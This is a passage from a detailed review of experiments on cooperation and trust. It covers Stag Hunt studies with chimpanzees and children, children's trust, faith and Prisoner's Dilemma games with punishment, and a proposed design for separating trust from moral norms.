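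Both chimpanzees went for the better food in 91 percent of trials. One went first and the other followed, and they rarely communicated or checked on each other before deciding. If the follower was slow, the leader sometimes tried to attract its attention. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* reports that leaders mostly did this with actions such as clapping, stomping and banging on the grid.

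A Stag Hunt is much easier when the players move one after the other. The second player takes no risk by joining a partner she can see already waiting at the stag. The first player does take a risk, but only has to expect the second to notice and to prefer more food to less. To succeed often in their version of the game, chimpanzees therefore need some ability to predict a partner, but very little trust.

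In their first experiment, Duguid and colleagues gave a similar game to 20 pairs of four-year-olds. Each child had a box of sweet rice puffs behind a door that locked if she let go of it. A box of gummy bears about three metres away opened if both children pulled ropes at the same time. When the gummy bears appeared, the children had 15 seconds to get them.

Two pre-tests checked that each child understood the game. In one, an adult waited beside the gummy bears, and the child had to leave her rice puffs to join the adult. In the other, the adult left the room, and the child had to stay with her rice puffs. Children passed if they got at least two out of three right in each test. These tests show that the children knew they needed a partner. They don't show why the children cooperated when they had one, because a child with a strong sense of duty would also stay with her rice puffs if there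 was nobody to help.

The pairs of children got the gummy bears in 95 percent of trials when they could see each other throughout, and in 97 percent when a curtain separated them at the start. They spoke about the game before leaving their rice puffs only 6 percent of the time. They talked more after leaving, often to hurry the other child. Like the chimpanzees, they could just have been following whoever went first.

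### When the partner is hidden

The other two experiments raised the risk. Duguid and colleagues made the hare more valuable, using fruit syrup for the chimpanzees and chocolate cereal for the children. They also masked or removed sounds that a player could use to tell when the stag had arrived or when her partner had left the hare. In half the trials, a longer barrier hid the players from each other until both had reached the stag, so a leader could no longer count on being seen.

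Ten chimpanzees played in 20 different pairings, and 48 children played in 24 pairs. The table combines trials with and without the barrier. The children's figures for trials in which only one player or neither left are derived from how often individuals and pairs went for the stag.

| | Children, low risk | Children, high risk | Chimpanzees, low risk | Chimpanzees, high risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
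| Both went for the stag | 96% | 85% | 91% | 53% |
| Only one went | 3% | 7% | 7% | 32% |
| Both stayed with the hare | 1% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Communicated before either left the hare | 4% | 48% | 0% | 0% |

Individual chimpanzees went for the stag 69 percent of the time in the high-risk game. If they had decided independently at that rate, both would have gone in about 48 percent of trials, and the actual figure was only slightly higher. Individual children went for the stag 88 percent of the time. If they had decided independently, one child would have gone alone in about 21 percent of trials, but only 7 percent of trials ended that way. The children were much better than the chimpanzees at matching their partner's choice, although some pairs may have matched because both children were equally keen or equally cautious.

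The children seem to have managed this partly by talking. In 21 of the 24 pairs, at least one child spoke about the game or called to her partner before either had left the hare. They mostly announced that the prize had arrived, with remarks such as "the balls are there!" (the gummy bears were now inside red balls). Once they had left, they were more likely to give instructions such as "Hurry up!" The chimpanzees called or gestured only after going for the stag, and there was no clear evidence that they did so more often when the risk was higher.

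Duguid and colleagues conclude that the extra risk had no effect on the children's success. They write in their discussion that pairs succeeded in over 90 percent of high-risk trials, but they report 84.7 percent in their results. The pairs failed in 5 of 120 trials in the low-risk game and in about 22 of 144 in the high-risk game. The conclusion is too strong because the statistical test found no clear difference but does not rule one out.

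Talking also can't account for all of the children's success. They spoke before deciding in 48 percent of trials but succeeded in 85 percent, so they must have succeeded without talking beforehand in at least 37 percent. Some may have assumed that their partner had also seen the prize and wanted it as much as they did. Others may have got the idea of announcing the prize from an adult. When a child repeatedly failed the pre-tests, the experimenter told her "The gummibears are here" and invited her to come and pull, which is close to what many children later told each other.

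An announcement like this can make it safer to go for the stag, even if no one promises anything. The partner learns from it that the stag is there and that the speaker knows it. If both children obviously prefer gummy bears to cereal, each can then be fairly sure what the other will do. The experiment did not test whether children who made such announcements felt obliged to go for the stag.

### Whether risky hunting made humans talk

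The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on both the tube game and the gummy bear game, thinks much of what is distinctive about humans began with hunting together. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) argue that early humans came to depend on each other for food, and that this led to human forms of cooperation, thought and communication. On this view, pointing, miming and eventually language could have evolved because they helped people coordinate when hunting large prey was risky.

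The high-risk game fits this theory, since children started talking when coordination became harder, but chimpanzees did not. But that game changed several things at once, and the species could also have differed in their attitudes to risk. Duguid, Wyman and colleagues removed the safe option in *The strategies used by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)* (2020). Two players each chose one of four buttons and got equal rewards if their choices matched. They could see each other and communicate freely.

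Both species learned to match. The children did so quickly and adjusted easily to new partners, while the chimpanzees had to settle on a button again with each new partner and got no faster with practice. Since nobody had to give up a safe reward, a greater fear of risk probably isn't the only reason the chimpanzees did worse in the Stag Hunt.

These results do not show what communication originally evolved for. Four-year-olds have spent years learning to talk from adults, so they would probably use speech in a risky game even if language had evolved for some other purpose. Researchers also disagree about how much wild chimpanzees communicate. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* criticises Tomasello for treating the calls chimpanzees make during group hunts as mere excitement, and argues that large groups could not coordinate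 a hunt without communicating. Wild chimpanzees also call before travelling together, but Duguid and colleagues think the callers may already have decided to leave, much like a chimpanzee at the stag clapping for its partner.

Children may also hunt the stag because they like doing things together. When chimpanzees could get the same food alone or with a partner, they chose each option equally often, whereas children preferred to collaborate, according to *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*. Enjoying collaboration would lower a player's threshold for hunting the stag, as a conditional norm does, so a child who likes collaborating would behave like one who thinks it right to do her share.

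### Players who have to discover the payoffs

All these children had training and passed tests before they played. Brosnan, Parrish and colleagues (2011), in *Comparative Economics*, wanted to compare species without giving humans the advantage of instructions. Pairs of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and American students each chose between two tokens. If both chose the stag token, each received four units of reward. The hare token always earned one unit, and choosing stag alone earned nothing. The animals received fruit, and the students received 25 cents a unit. The students were told little more than that they would make decisions with red and blue chips and might be paid in quarters.

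| | Pairs tested | Pairs that settled on stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capuchins | 6 | 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 14 | 2 |
| Students | 26 | 5 |

Brosnan and colleagues call hare risk-dominant because it guarantees a reward. By Harsanyi and Selten's definition, however, stag is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant here. A player who knows the payoffs should choose stag if she thinks the chance that her partner will choose it is more than one quarter, so she should choose it even if she has no idea what her partner will do.

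Nearly all of Dal Bó and colleagues' students, who knew the payoffs, ended up hunting stag in a game with almost the same threshold. The two experiments differ in other ways, but many of Brosnan's students probably failed because they never worked out what the stag token could earn. In eight of the 26 pairs, the two students never both chose the stag token in the same round during 40 rounds, so they never saw the four-unit reward. Anyone who chose it alone got nothing, which made it look worthless.

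Experience with similar tasks may have helped the chimpanzees. Both successful pairs lived at a research centre in Georgia, and the more successful one had been familiar with interactive tasks since infancy. That pair kept choosing stag when a partition hid the partners' choices from each other and when the experimenters introduced new tokens. The ten pairs from a centre in Texas never settled on stag. Partners in six of these pairs tended to match each other's choices, but they did so on hare as readily as on stag. *Anything for a cheerio* reports that capuchins also did better in a later version of the game, coordinating consistently even when the payoffs were unequal.

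An online Stag Hunt study in 2025 tested the effect of training on 136 pairs of children, aged eight on average, and 113 pairs of college students. Each pair played ten rounds, and some pairs were first trained on the rewards. The students cooperated more successfully than the children. Training helped overall, though its effect faded over the rounds. Without training, students gradually learned to cooperate but children did not. Age differences in this game may therefore reflect how quickly players work out the payoffs as well as how much they trust each other.

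Players in the online game could talk, and pairs who discussed the rewards cooperated more, while pairs who made competitive remarks cooperated less. Discussing the rewards may not have caused the cooperation, because players who already understood the game had more to say about it. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* reports a separate experiment that randomly assigned student pairs to communicate or not, which is better evidence that talking itself helps.

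Neither chatting about unrelated topics nor the players' relationship to each other made a difference in the 2025 game. If cooperation had depended mainly on liking or trusting a particular partner, both would probably have mattered. But trust couldn't have had much effect on pairs who didn't know that choosing stag together brought a larger reward, since they had no reason to try it even with someone they trusted.

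## Children in trust and reciprocity games

Unlike a partner in a Stag Hunt, the trustee in a trust game would do better by keeping everything. A child who still hands the trustee a coin may expect something back or may just be giving it away. Researchers tell the two apart with a giving game in which the partner can't repay, as in Cox's experiments with adults.

### Investing a coin at four and six

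Rosati, Benjamin and colleagues (2019), in *Economic trust in young children*, built a trust game for children around a tray with four slots, three of which already hold coins. On each turn, the child gets one coin and can drop it into her own jar or add it to the tray. Only a full tray slides across the table to the partner, who then divides the four coins. The child gets two coins if the partner splits them equally and none if the partner is selfish. A child who cares only about her own coins should therefore add her coin to the tray if she thinks the chance of an equal split is above one half.

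In *Children show economic trust for both ingroup and outgroup partners*, Grueneisen, Rosati and Warneken (2021) report that both four- and six-year-olds gave up their coin more often in a trust game than in a giving game where the partner could not return anything. Children preferred to keep the coin in the giving game, so generosity alone can't explain why they invested in the trust game.

Concern for the partner may still have helped, since even when it is too weak to make a child give in the giving game, it can lead her to invest in the trust game. If she values each of her partner's coins at a tenth of one of her own, her threshold for investing falls from one half to one third.

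Rosati and colleagues also tested whether children invest more in trustworthy partners. The children first learned that one partner shared and another kept everything, then played eight turns with each. Over the game, six-year-olds invested increasingly in the partner who shared and less in the one who didn't, while four-year-olds invested less in both. Wang and Warneken (2026), in *Trusting Wisely?*, suggest that being let down by one partner may have made the younger children less willing to invest in either. They describe the four-year-olds' preference for the trustworthy partner as only a trend, while Grueneisen and colleagues write that both ages told the partners apart. On either account, the older children were better at directing their investments to the trustworthy partner.

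### Helpers, hinderers, leaders and bullies

Children can also judge a partner by how that partner has treated other people. Margoni, Nava and Surian (2019), in *Children selectively favor leaders and prosocial agents in an economic exchange*, had children aged four to five and seven to eight play a trust game with characters they had already learned about. Some characters had helped or hindered someone, and others had power over a group because it respected them (leaders) or feared them (bullies).

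The younger children invested more with the leader than with the bully, and less with the hinderer than with a neutral character. They did not yet trust the helper more than the hinderer, but this preference grew with age because older children were more willing to trust the helper.

Children might favour a helper because they expect him to repay them, or because they think he deserves a reward. The second reason is downstream indirect reciprocity. To test for it, Margoni and colleagues had another group of the younger children play a giving game with the helper and hinderer. These children shared less than those in the trust game, so neither altruism nor a wish to reward good behaviour can account for all the investment.

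But this result concerns how much children invested in total, and it does not explain why they preferred some characters to others. If they favoured the leader because they expected him to repay, the gap between what they gave the leader and the bully should shrink when repayment is impossible. Margoni and colleagues did not test this, because they did not use the leader and bully in the giving game. The seven- and eight-year-olds, who were the ones who favoured helpers, did not play that game either. Wang and Warneken write that the design could not separate trust from generosity. Their criticism is fair for the choice between partners, but too harsh for the result about total investment.

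Wang and Warneken also describe an experiment by Evans and colleagues that changed the partner's incentives. Compared with four- and five-year-olds, nine- and ten-year-olds invested less when the partner was tempted to keep the money and more when they knew he was trustworthy. Older children thus seem to think about what the partner stands to gain as well as whether he is nice.

Some evidence also comes from children in the trustee's role. Amir and colleagues found that children aged five to eight returned more when they knew they had been given something out of trust rather than generosity. A gift and an investment are both kind, so a general wish to repay kindness would not obviously produce this difference. The children may have thought they owed an investor a share, or they may have wanted to avoid disappointing someone who expected one.

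### Learning about an unreliable partner

Real partners are rarely as consistent as the ones Rosati and colleagues used. Wang and Warneken gave 96 children aged six to eleven a computer version of the same game, in which one partner split the coins equally 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Investing a coin earned an average of 1.6 coins with the reliable partner and 0.4 with the unreliable one, while keeping it always earned 1. The children played 20 turns with each partner and invested more with the reliable one, but the difference was only about eight percentage points and did not clearly grow during the game.

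*How does children's trust evolve in a repeated trust game?* (Wang and Warneken, 2025), a conference summary of the same experiment, called this a gap between knowledge and behaviour. It reported that the children had identified the reliable partner yet invested in him no more often than chance. The full results make the gap look smaller. Only 60 of the 96 children picked out the right partner afterwards, when guessing would have produced about 48, so many of them had little knowledge to act on. The 60 who got it right did distinguish more between the partners, by about 13 points.

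Before the game, the children expected to get back about 1.3 coins on average for each coin they invested. That return should have led a selfish child who didn't mind risk to invest, but the children invested only about half the time or less. Adults in Dunning and colleagues' $5 game, by contrast, trusted more often than their stated expectations justified. Children who expected more coins back invested more, with both partners, so expectations still mattered.

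### The faith game

Investing in a trust game always benefits the partner, so researchers can never completely rule out concern for the partner as a child's motive. The faith game avoids this problem. One child receives some stickers and decides whether to share them. A second child, who doesn't know what the first decided, chooses between a small sure reward and whatever the first child left for her. Her choice doesn't affect what the first child gets.

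In Grueneisen and colleagues' version, children chose between two stickers for certain and an envelope that held three stickers if the partner had shared and none if he had kept all six of his. These are the 15/10/0 payoffs divided by five, so the threshold belief is again two thirds.

The experimenters assigned children aged six and seven to an orange or a green team and introduced each child by phone to two fictitious partners, one from each team. For half the children, the partners appeared to see the child's team colours and confirmed that they knew whether they were teammates. For the other half, only the child knew. Adults trust members of their own group more in this game, particularly when both players know they share a group, presumably because they expect group members to look after each other.

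The 62 children in the analysis chose the partner's envelope 58 percent of the time, and 57 percent of the time they said they expected the partner to have shared. Children who expected sharing were much more likely to choose the envelope. The children expected teammates to share more often than outsiders but trusted the two about equally. Whether the partner knew which team the child was on made no clear difference.

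The apparent mismatch between what the children believed and what they chose may only reflect the small size of the experiment. A rough calculation from the reported effects suggests that the difference in expectations should have raised trust in teammates by at most six or seven percentage points. With 62 children making three choices for each partner, an effect of that size could easily go undetected.

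Grueneisen and colleagues take the children's willingness to choose the envelope as a sign of fairly strong trust in others, since the choice made sense only for a child who was at least 67 percent sure that the partner had shared. But some children may have underestimated the risk. In a comprehension check, only 72 percent correctly said what they would get if the partner had not shared, though the experimenters corrected the others. Young children also tend to like gambles, as Grueneisen and colleagues acknowledge, and the experimenters did not offer these children a lottery with the same prizes for comparison. Some children may therefore have chosen the envelope over two sure stickers because they liked the gamble, not because they trusted the partner.

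The same doubt applies to their earlier experiment, in which 32 four- and six-year-olds played Rosati and colleagues' coin game with two puppets. The children invested 71 percent of the time, and the puppet's team again made no difference. In each set of practice rounds, each puppet had shared once and kept everything once. A child who expected the puppets to keep sharing half the time would have expected to earn the same amount by keeping her coin as by investing it.

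### Whether trust grows with age

Experiments with older children suggest that trust rises with age, even though four-year-olds already invest about 70 percent of the time. In *How trust in social dilemmas evolves with age*, Kocher (2015) concludes from a review of trust games that trust and trustworthiness both rise until adolescence. Trustworthiness reaches the adult level at about 15 or 16, and trust only around adulthood.

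One of the main experiments behind this conclusion is Sutter and Kocher's 2007 comparison of age groups. Students might have trusted more than schoolchildren because the money meant something different to them, so Sutter and Kocher had some students play for very small amounts. This did not noticeably change the students' choices.

*Sharing and giving across adolescence* reports no change with age in trust or reciprocity, and its nine-year-olds already trusted their friends. Sutter and Kocher found low trust in children, but they measured trust in strangers. Children may therefore be able to trust long before they trust strangers.

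The coin games don't fit this pattern well, and probably shouldn't be made to. A four-year-old who pushes a tray to a puppet is in quite a different situation from a sixteen-year-old who divides money with an anonymous classmate. Kocher warns that instructions suitable for a six-year-old can sound odd to an eighteen-year-old. Most of this research also compares different children at one point in time, so differences between age groups could arise because the children grew up at different times.

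### A Prisoner's Dilemma for kindergarten children

In trust games with one partner, no one else can hear about a child's behaviour or punish it. Bašić, Bindra and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of both with 929 children aged three to six in Austrian kindergartens, and reported the results in *The roots of cooperation*, a discussion paper from a Max Planck Institute in Bonn. The children played on tablets and exchanged the tokens they won for small presents.

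In each of five rounds, a child could keep one token or give her partner two. If both gave, each got two tokens, and if both kept, each got one. If only one gave, she got nothing and her partner got three. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Skyrms's repeated example. The percentages below cover the 814 children who showed they understood the game.

| Condition | Partner | What was added | Children who gave |
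| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | new each round | nothing | 29% |
| Indirect reciprocity | new each round | both saw each other's earlier choices | 24% |
| Direct reciprocity | same throughout | both saw each other's earlier choices | 28% |
| Third-party punishment | new each round | another child could punish keeping | 68% |

The punisher was a child from another kindergarten who had one token. She could keep it, or throw it away to destroy everything earned in that round by a child who had kept hers. She could not punish a child who gave.

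In the first round, 21 to 23 percent of children gave in each of the three conditions without punishment. Children who understood that a good record might benefit them later should have given more in the two reciprocity conditions. In an earlier version of their paper, Bašić and colleagues (2021) concluded that young children do not foresee the benefits of building a reputation.

The children did respond to others' reputations. Bašić and colleagues scored each of a partner's earlier choices as plus one for giving and minus one for keeping. With a fixed partner, each extra point made a child about five percentage points more likely to give. Before the last round, a partner who had always given was eight points ahead of one who had always kept, so a child would be roughly 40 percentage points more likely to give to the first than to the second. With new partners, the effect was smaller and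 less certain.

As in the Zurich helping game, a constant concern for others can't explain why children favoured generous partners, because what the child gave up and what the partner gained didn't depend on the partner's earlier behaviour. When the partner was a stranger the child would not meet again, favouring a generous one suggests a conditional motive, such as a norm of helping those who help or a dislike of ending up ahead of a partner who gives. Young children may also have copied what they saw on the screen.

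Such conditional behaviour can't raise cooperation much when few children start by giving. When 22 percent of children give in the first round, both children in a pair give only about one time in twenty. Most children therefore had a partner who kept, and they responded by keeping too.

Children also respond to how their peers treat others outside the laboratory. Kato-Shimizu, Onishi and colleagues (2013), in *Preschool Children's Behavioral Tendency toward Social Indirect Reciprocity*, watched five- and six-year-olds at a nursery school and found that they were kinder to a classmate after seeing that classmate help somebody else. Upstream reciprocity also seems to start early. Neuroscience News' *4-year olds who receive a kindness pay it forward* describes experiments in which Stefen Beeler-Duden and Amrisha Vaish helped some three- and four-year-olds during a game but not others, then gave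 all of them a chance to share stickers.

Five-year-olds can also manage their own reputations in simpler situations. Grueneisen and colleagues cite experiments in which children of about this age shared more when members of their own group were watching, or chose to share with someone who could later pick them as a play partner. The benefit was easy to see in those experiments, whereas in the tablet game a child had to realise that an unknown partner would look at her record in a later round and might give her tokens because of it.

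### Punishment and reciprocity at later ages

Reciprocity becomes more effective as children get older. *The shadow of the future promotes cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Blake, Rand and colleagues, 2015) found that ten- and eleven-year-olds cooperated substantially more when they kept the same partner. *Third party punishment increases cooperation in children through (misaligned) expectations* (Lergetporer, Angerer and colleagues, 2014) found that children aged seven to eleven cooperated more when a third party could punish them.

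The table gives each mechanism's effect in standard deviations, so a value of 1 means the average rose by one standard deviation.

| Players | Punishment | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 3 to 6, Bašić and colleagues | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Aged 7 to 11, Lergetporer and colleagues | 0.80 | not tested | not tested |
| Aged 10 and 11, Blake and colleagues | not tested | 0.31 | not tested |
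| Adults, 105 studies | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Punishment has the largest effect at every age for which there is a comparison. The numbers down each column are less comparable than they look, because the adult studies used many different designs. Some adult studies in the last column let players gossip or choose their partners, which the kindergarten children could not do. It would therefore be risky to conclude from the first column that punishment matters less as people grow up.

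### Why the threat of punishment works

In the kindergarten experiment, 64 percent of children gave in the first round of the punishment condition, before anyone had punished them in the real game. But they had already seen animal characters punish keeping in two of the three practice rounds in which somebody kept a token.

The simplest explanation is fear of losing tokens. Fifty-five percent of the punishers chose to punish, which changes the average payoffs as follows.

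| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child gives | 2 | 0 |
| Child keeps, no punisher | 3 | 1 |
| Child keeps, 55 percent chance of punishment | 1.35 | 0.45 |

The threat of punishment turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, as the penalties for defecting did in the earlier example. Here the threshold is 0.41, so a selfish child who knew the chance of punishment would still keep her token if she expected only 22 percent of others to give, the rate in the other conditions. To give out of fear alone, she would have to believe the chance of punishment was about 70 percent. The practice rounds may have led some children to believe it was close to that.

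So expectations about the partner probably matter too. Bašić and colleagues did not ask children what they expected, because kindergarten teachers advised that this would be too much for them. Lergetporer and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment with older children. They trace the extra cooperation under the threat of third-party punishment to two beliefs. The children misjudged how often third parties would punish, and cooperating would have earned them the most if they had been right. They also correctly expected the threat to make their partners cooperate more, and they were more willing to cooperate with someone who would do the same.

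A punisher who can punish only keeping may also teach children that keeping is wrong. Such a moral effect could have contributed to the high rate of giving in the first round. So could the presence of a third child, since children share more when certain people are watching. No group in the kindergarten experiment played in front of an observer who could not punish, so the effect of being watched cannot be separated from the effect of the threat.

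The age differences fit calculation better than a growing sense of duty. Older children gave more than younger ones when punishment was possible, but tended to give less in the other conditions. If children had been learning that giving was right, one would expect the older ones to give more in every condition. Children who scored higher on a reasoning test also responded more strongly to the threat of punishment.

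Being punished had an effect of its own. In the next round, 61 percent of children who had just lost their tokens gave, compared with 35 percent of those who had kept a token without being punished. Bašić and colleagues had collected the punishers' decisions beforehand and assigned them to pairs at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from punishers targeting a particular kind of child. But a child who has just lost her tokens learns both that keeping is risky and that someone objected to it, and either could have led her to give.

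Experiments with adults suggest that the message matters. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports that people cooperated less when punishers earned money by punishing, even before anyone had punished them, and that payment changed how participants saw the social norms. If people cooperated only out of fear, they should behave better when a punisher has more reason to punish. However, the drop disappeared when punishers could act only against unfair offers, so participants may have worried that a paid punisher would fine them whatever they did, which would remove the point of being fair. The Austrian children had no such worry, because nobody could punish them for giving.

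The punishers may offer the most direct evidence of a moral norm. They gave up a token, gained nothing, and would never meet the children involved. Arini, Wiggs and Kenward (2021) conclude from another study that children probably punish to deter bad behaviour or because they feel they ought to. But in *Costly third-party punishment in young children* (2015), six-year-olds punished unfair divisions more than fair ones and five-year-olds did not, and children punished less when they had to give something up to do it. By that standard, most of the kindergarten punishers were probably too young to judge fairness reliably. They could throw their token away only when somebody had kept one, and this made that child's tokens break in half on the screen, so some punishers may just have wanted to see that.

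## What an experiment would have to show

To find out whether cooperation rests on trust or on a moral norm, an experimenter has to keep what a player expects her partner to do fixed while changing her other reasons to cooperate. The Stag Hunt experiments by Jansson and Eriksson and by Capraro and colleagues come close to this, but neither team measured what players expected of their partners.

Researchers have got further with the trust game. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) let students keep $5 or risk it to get $10, once with a trustee and once with a ball from an urn. They told the students the odds, which were the same both times. To make the stated odds true, they had first asked 77 other students at Cornell University to decide, as trustees, whether to return money. They sorted these real decisions into a group in which 80 percent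 had returned money and a group in which 46 percent had, and each student played against a trustee from one of these groups.

| Stated chance of success | Bet on the urn | Trusted the trustee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46% | 28.6% | 54.3% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 70.0% |

Fetchenhauer and Dunning conclude that trusting is not just a decision about risk, because the odds clearly affected how many people gambled in a lottery but not how many trusted. But only 35 people heard the lower odds and 40 the higher ones. The data are consistent with anything from a small fall in trust to a rise of nearly 40 percentage points, so they do not show that people ignored the odds. There is better evidence that the odds affected trust less than they affected gambling.

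Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, found the opposite. Their 200 online participants each made 24 decisions about either trustees or lotteries, with chances taken from the choices of 100 earlier trustees. People trusted slightly more often than they gambled (52 against 44 percent), but the stated chance affected trust more than gambling. This may be because the chance of a return was closely tied to how much the trustee stood to gain by keeping the money, which investors could see and may have reacted to as well. A new experiment should therefore keep the payoffs fixed while varying the chance.

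### The same player in three tasks

The payoffs in the 15/10/0 example are suitable. In the first stage, the experimenters collect real choices from Stag Hunt players and from trustees. For each game, they sort these people into seven groups of 20, in which 1, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 or 19 people cooperated. The true chance that a randomly chosen member cooperated is therefore 5, 25, 40, 55, 70, 85 or 95 percent, depending on the group. In *Trust, Beliefs and Cooperation*, Kim, Putterman and Zhang (2019) similarly used trust-game decisions to form groups that differed in how trusting or trustworthy their members were.

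In the second stage, a new player hears one of the seven chances, say 55 percent, and makes three decisions:

- In the **lottery**, she takes a sure 10 or draws from 20 balls, of which 11 pay 15 and the rest pay nothing.
- In the **Stag Hunt**, she hunts hare or stag with a partner drawn from 20 earlier players, of whom 11 hunted stag.
- In the **trust game**, she keeps 10 or sends it to a trustee drawn from 20 people, of whom 11 chose to return 15.

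The experimenters pay the participant for one of the three decisions, picked at random. Her partner has already chosen but doesn't get paid until she has chosen too, so her decision affects a real person.

Half the players also choose in private, and the other half know that future partners will see their choices. Within each half, some players learn that most people in a group of 20 thought hunting stag and sending money were right. The others learn that most people in a different group saw nothing wrong with playing safe. Both statements can be true if the experimenters sort real opinions the same way they sorted the choices.

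An experiment should cover the whole range of chances that a partner will hunt stag, because some motives affect choices only over a small part of it. Suppose that 60 of 100 players care only about their average earnings and 15 hunt stag out of unconditional duty. The other 25 follow a conditional norm worth 5, which gives them a threshold of 50 percent. At a stated chance of 55 percent, 40 players hunt stag. If they hear that most people see nothing wrong with hunting hare, the conditional norm stops affecting their choices and only 15 do. At 40 percent the same information changes nothing, because only the 15 dutiful players hunt stag with or without it. At 70 percent all 100 hunt stag whatever they hear. An experimenter who tested only 40 and 70 percent would wrongly conclude that nobody cared about approval.

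Some evidence suggests that motives do depend on the odds in this way. Engelmann (2019) registered a plan for 200 people to make a series of decisions like an investor's, in which a draw from an urn would determine whether the money came back. One urn's contents would match the real choices of other participants, and another's would be random. Some decisions would affect a second person and some would not. Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) report in *Decomposing Trust* that beliefs were a key driver of trust, and that other motives mattered only when people were optimistic enough about getting money back. This fits a conditional norm or mild altruism better than an unconditional duty, which should be easiest to see when a return is unlikely.

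### What each motive predicts

The table shows what a player would do if she had only one motive besides her own earnings. "Earlier" means she starts taking the risk at a lower stated chance than in the lottery.

| Motive | As the stated chance rises | At a 5 percent chance | Future partners see the choice | Most people approve of cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust alone | takes the risk from two thirds upwards in all three tasks | plays safe | no change | no change |
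| Risk aversion | waits for better odds, equally in all three tasks | plays safe | no change | no change |
| Betrayal aversion | waits for better odds with a person than in the lottery | plays safe | no change | no change |
| Concern for the partner | earlier in the Stag Hunt, earlier still in the trust game | hunts hare, but may send money | no change | no change |
| Unconditional norm | earlier in both games | still hunts stag and sends money if the norm is strong | no change | no change |
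| Conditional norm | earlier in both games | plays safe | no change | takes the risk earlier |
| Reputation | same as trust alone while choices are private | depends on what future partners reward | cooperates more | matters only if future partners see the choice |

Skyrms's claim that cooperation rests on trust would fail as a general account if about as many people hunted stag when their partner had a 5 percent chance of doing so as when the chance was 95 percent. If players started hunting stag at the same odds at which they started gambling in a lottery, their expectations would be enough to explain their choice. If they started hunting stag at lower odds than in the lottery, they would be relying on their expectations but would also have some other reason to cooperate.

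Risk aversion cannot explain why someone would refuse the lottery at 70 percent but hunt stag at the same odds.

To test for unconditional duty, the experimenters compare how many people hunt stag with how many take the lottery when the chance of success is 5 percent. A few people will take the lottery through carelessness or a love of long shots, and about as many will hunt stag for the same reasons. Only stag hunters beyond that number are evidence of duty. If there are none, an unconditional duty strong enough to outweigh the loss is rare at these stakes, though a weaker one could still lower people's thresholds for hunting stag.

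If people risk money on a person as readily as on a lottery, whatever the odds, betrayal aversion cannot be their strongest motive. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two studies that made this comparison, with 841 participants. The researchers made sure that people saw the odds as equally good in both tasks. The paper reports that people were more willing to risk money on a trustee than on a lottery. Some of them may still have feared betrayal but disliked insulting a stranger even more. The Stag Hunt is useful here because hunting hare is less of an insult than refusing to trust someone with money.

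It would count against a conditional norm based on other people's approval if information about approval made no difference to private choices at any stated chance that the partner would hunt stag. A player could still be following a personal rule that she would keep regardless of what others thought. If the information mattered only when future partners could see the choice, concern for reputation would better explain the result. Those partners should also see the odds the player faced, because otherwise they cannot tell a selfish hare hunter from one who had good reason to expect a hare-hunting partner.

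### Results that would remain ambiguous

Altruism and a conditional norm both make players hunt stag earlier, and the approval information might be too weak to separate them. It would help to add a fourth task, a lottery that pays a bystander whatever the Stag Hunt partner would have received. When the player draws a winning ball, the bystander gets 15 if she took the risk and nothing if she played safe. When she draws a losing ball, he gets 10 whichever she chose. An altruist should treat this lottery the same way as the Stag Hunt. Someone who believes in doing her share of a joint project would not have that reason to take the risk, because the lottery is not a joint project.

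Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe a similar comparison for the trust game. In it, 25 percent of people bet on a coin flip, 28 percent bet when the flip also gave another person the payoffs a trustee would receive, and 57 percent trusted a real trustee.

A result would be harder to interpret if stag hunting rose more slowly than gambling as the odds of success improved, so that more people took a risk on a person than on a gamble at low odds, and fewer did at high odds. Some players could feel a duty to cooperate while others fear betrayal, or people could pay less attention to odds when they concern other people.

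Li and colleagues found evidence of this with 248 students in Rotterdam. Without knowing the odds, some students bet on the marking of a hidden card, some on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and some on how a partner would divide money in a trust game. Those who bet on the trust game responded least to differences in likelihood, so betting on a person was relatively attractive when success was unlikely and relatively unattractive when it was likely. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's table shows a similar pattern, although their students knew the odds.

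A snack task would therefore be useful in the combined experiment. The player would bet on which of two snacks an earlier participant had chosen, with the same stated chance as in the other tasks. Choosing either snack breaks no duty and betrays nobody. If bets on snacks also rose slowly with the stated chance, at least part of the pattern in the Stag Hunt could be explained without duty or betrayal aversion.

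Even if stag hunting and gambling rose together, a duty to cooperate and a fear of being let down could be cancelling each other out.

### Measuring what people think is right

The experimenters also need to know whether a norm of hunting stag exists. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a way to measure norms separately from behaviour. In the study, 199 people read about a choice and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". A rater earned an extra $5 or $10 if her rating of one randomly selected action matched the most common rating in her session, so she had a reason to report what she thought others considered appropriate instead of her own opinion.

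The method can detect differences between actions that lead to the same payoffs. Krupka and Weber described two ways one person could end up with $8 and another with $2. When the first person started with $10 and gave away $2, the average rating was −0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. When both started with $5 and the first took $3 from the second, it was −0.67. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that ratings of giving in the dictator game hardly depended on whether the raters were givers, recipients or outsiders, which supports using raters who don't play the game.

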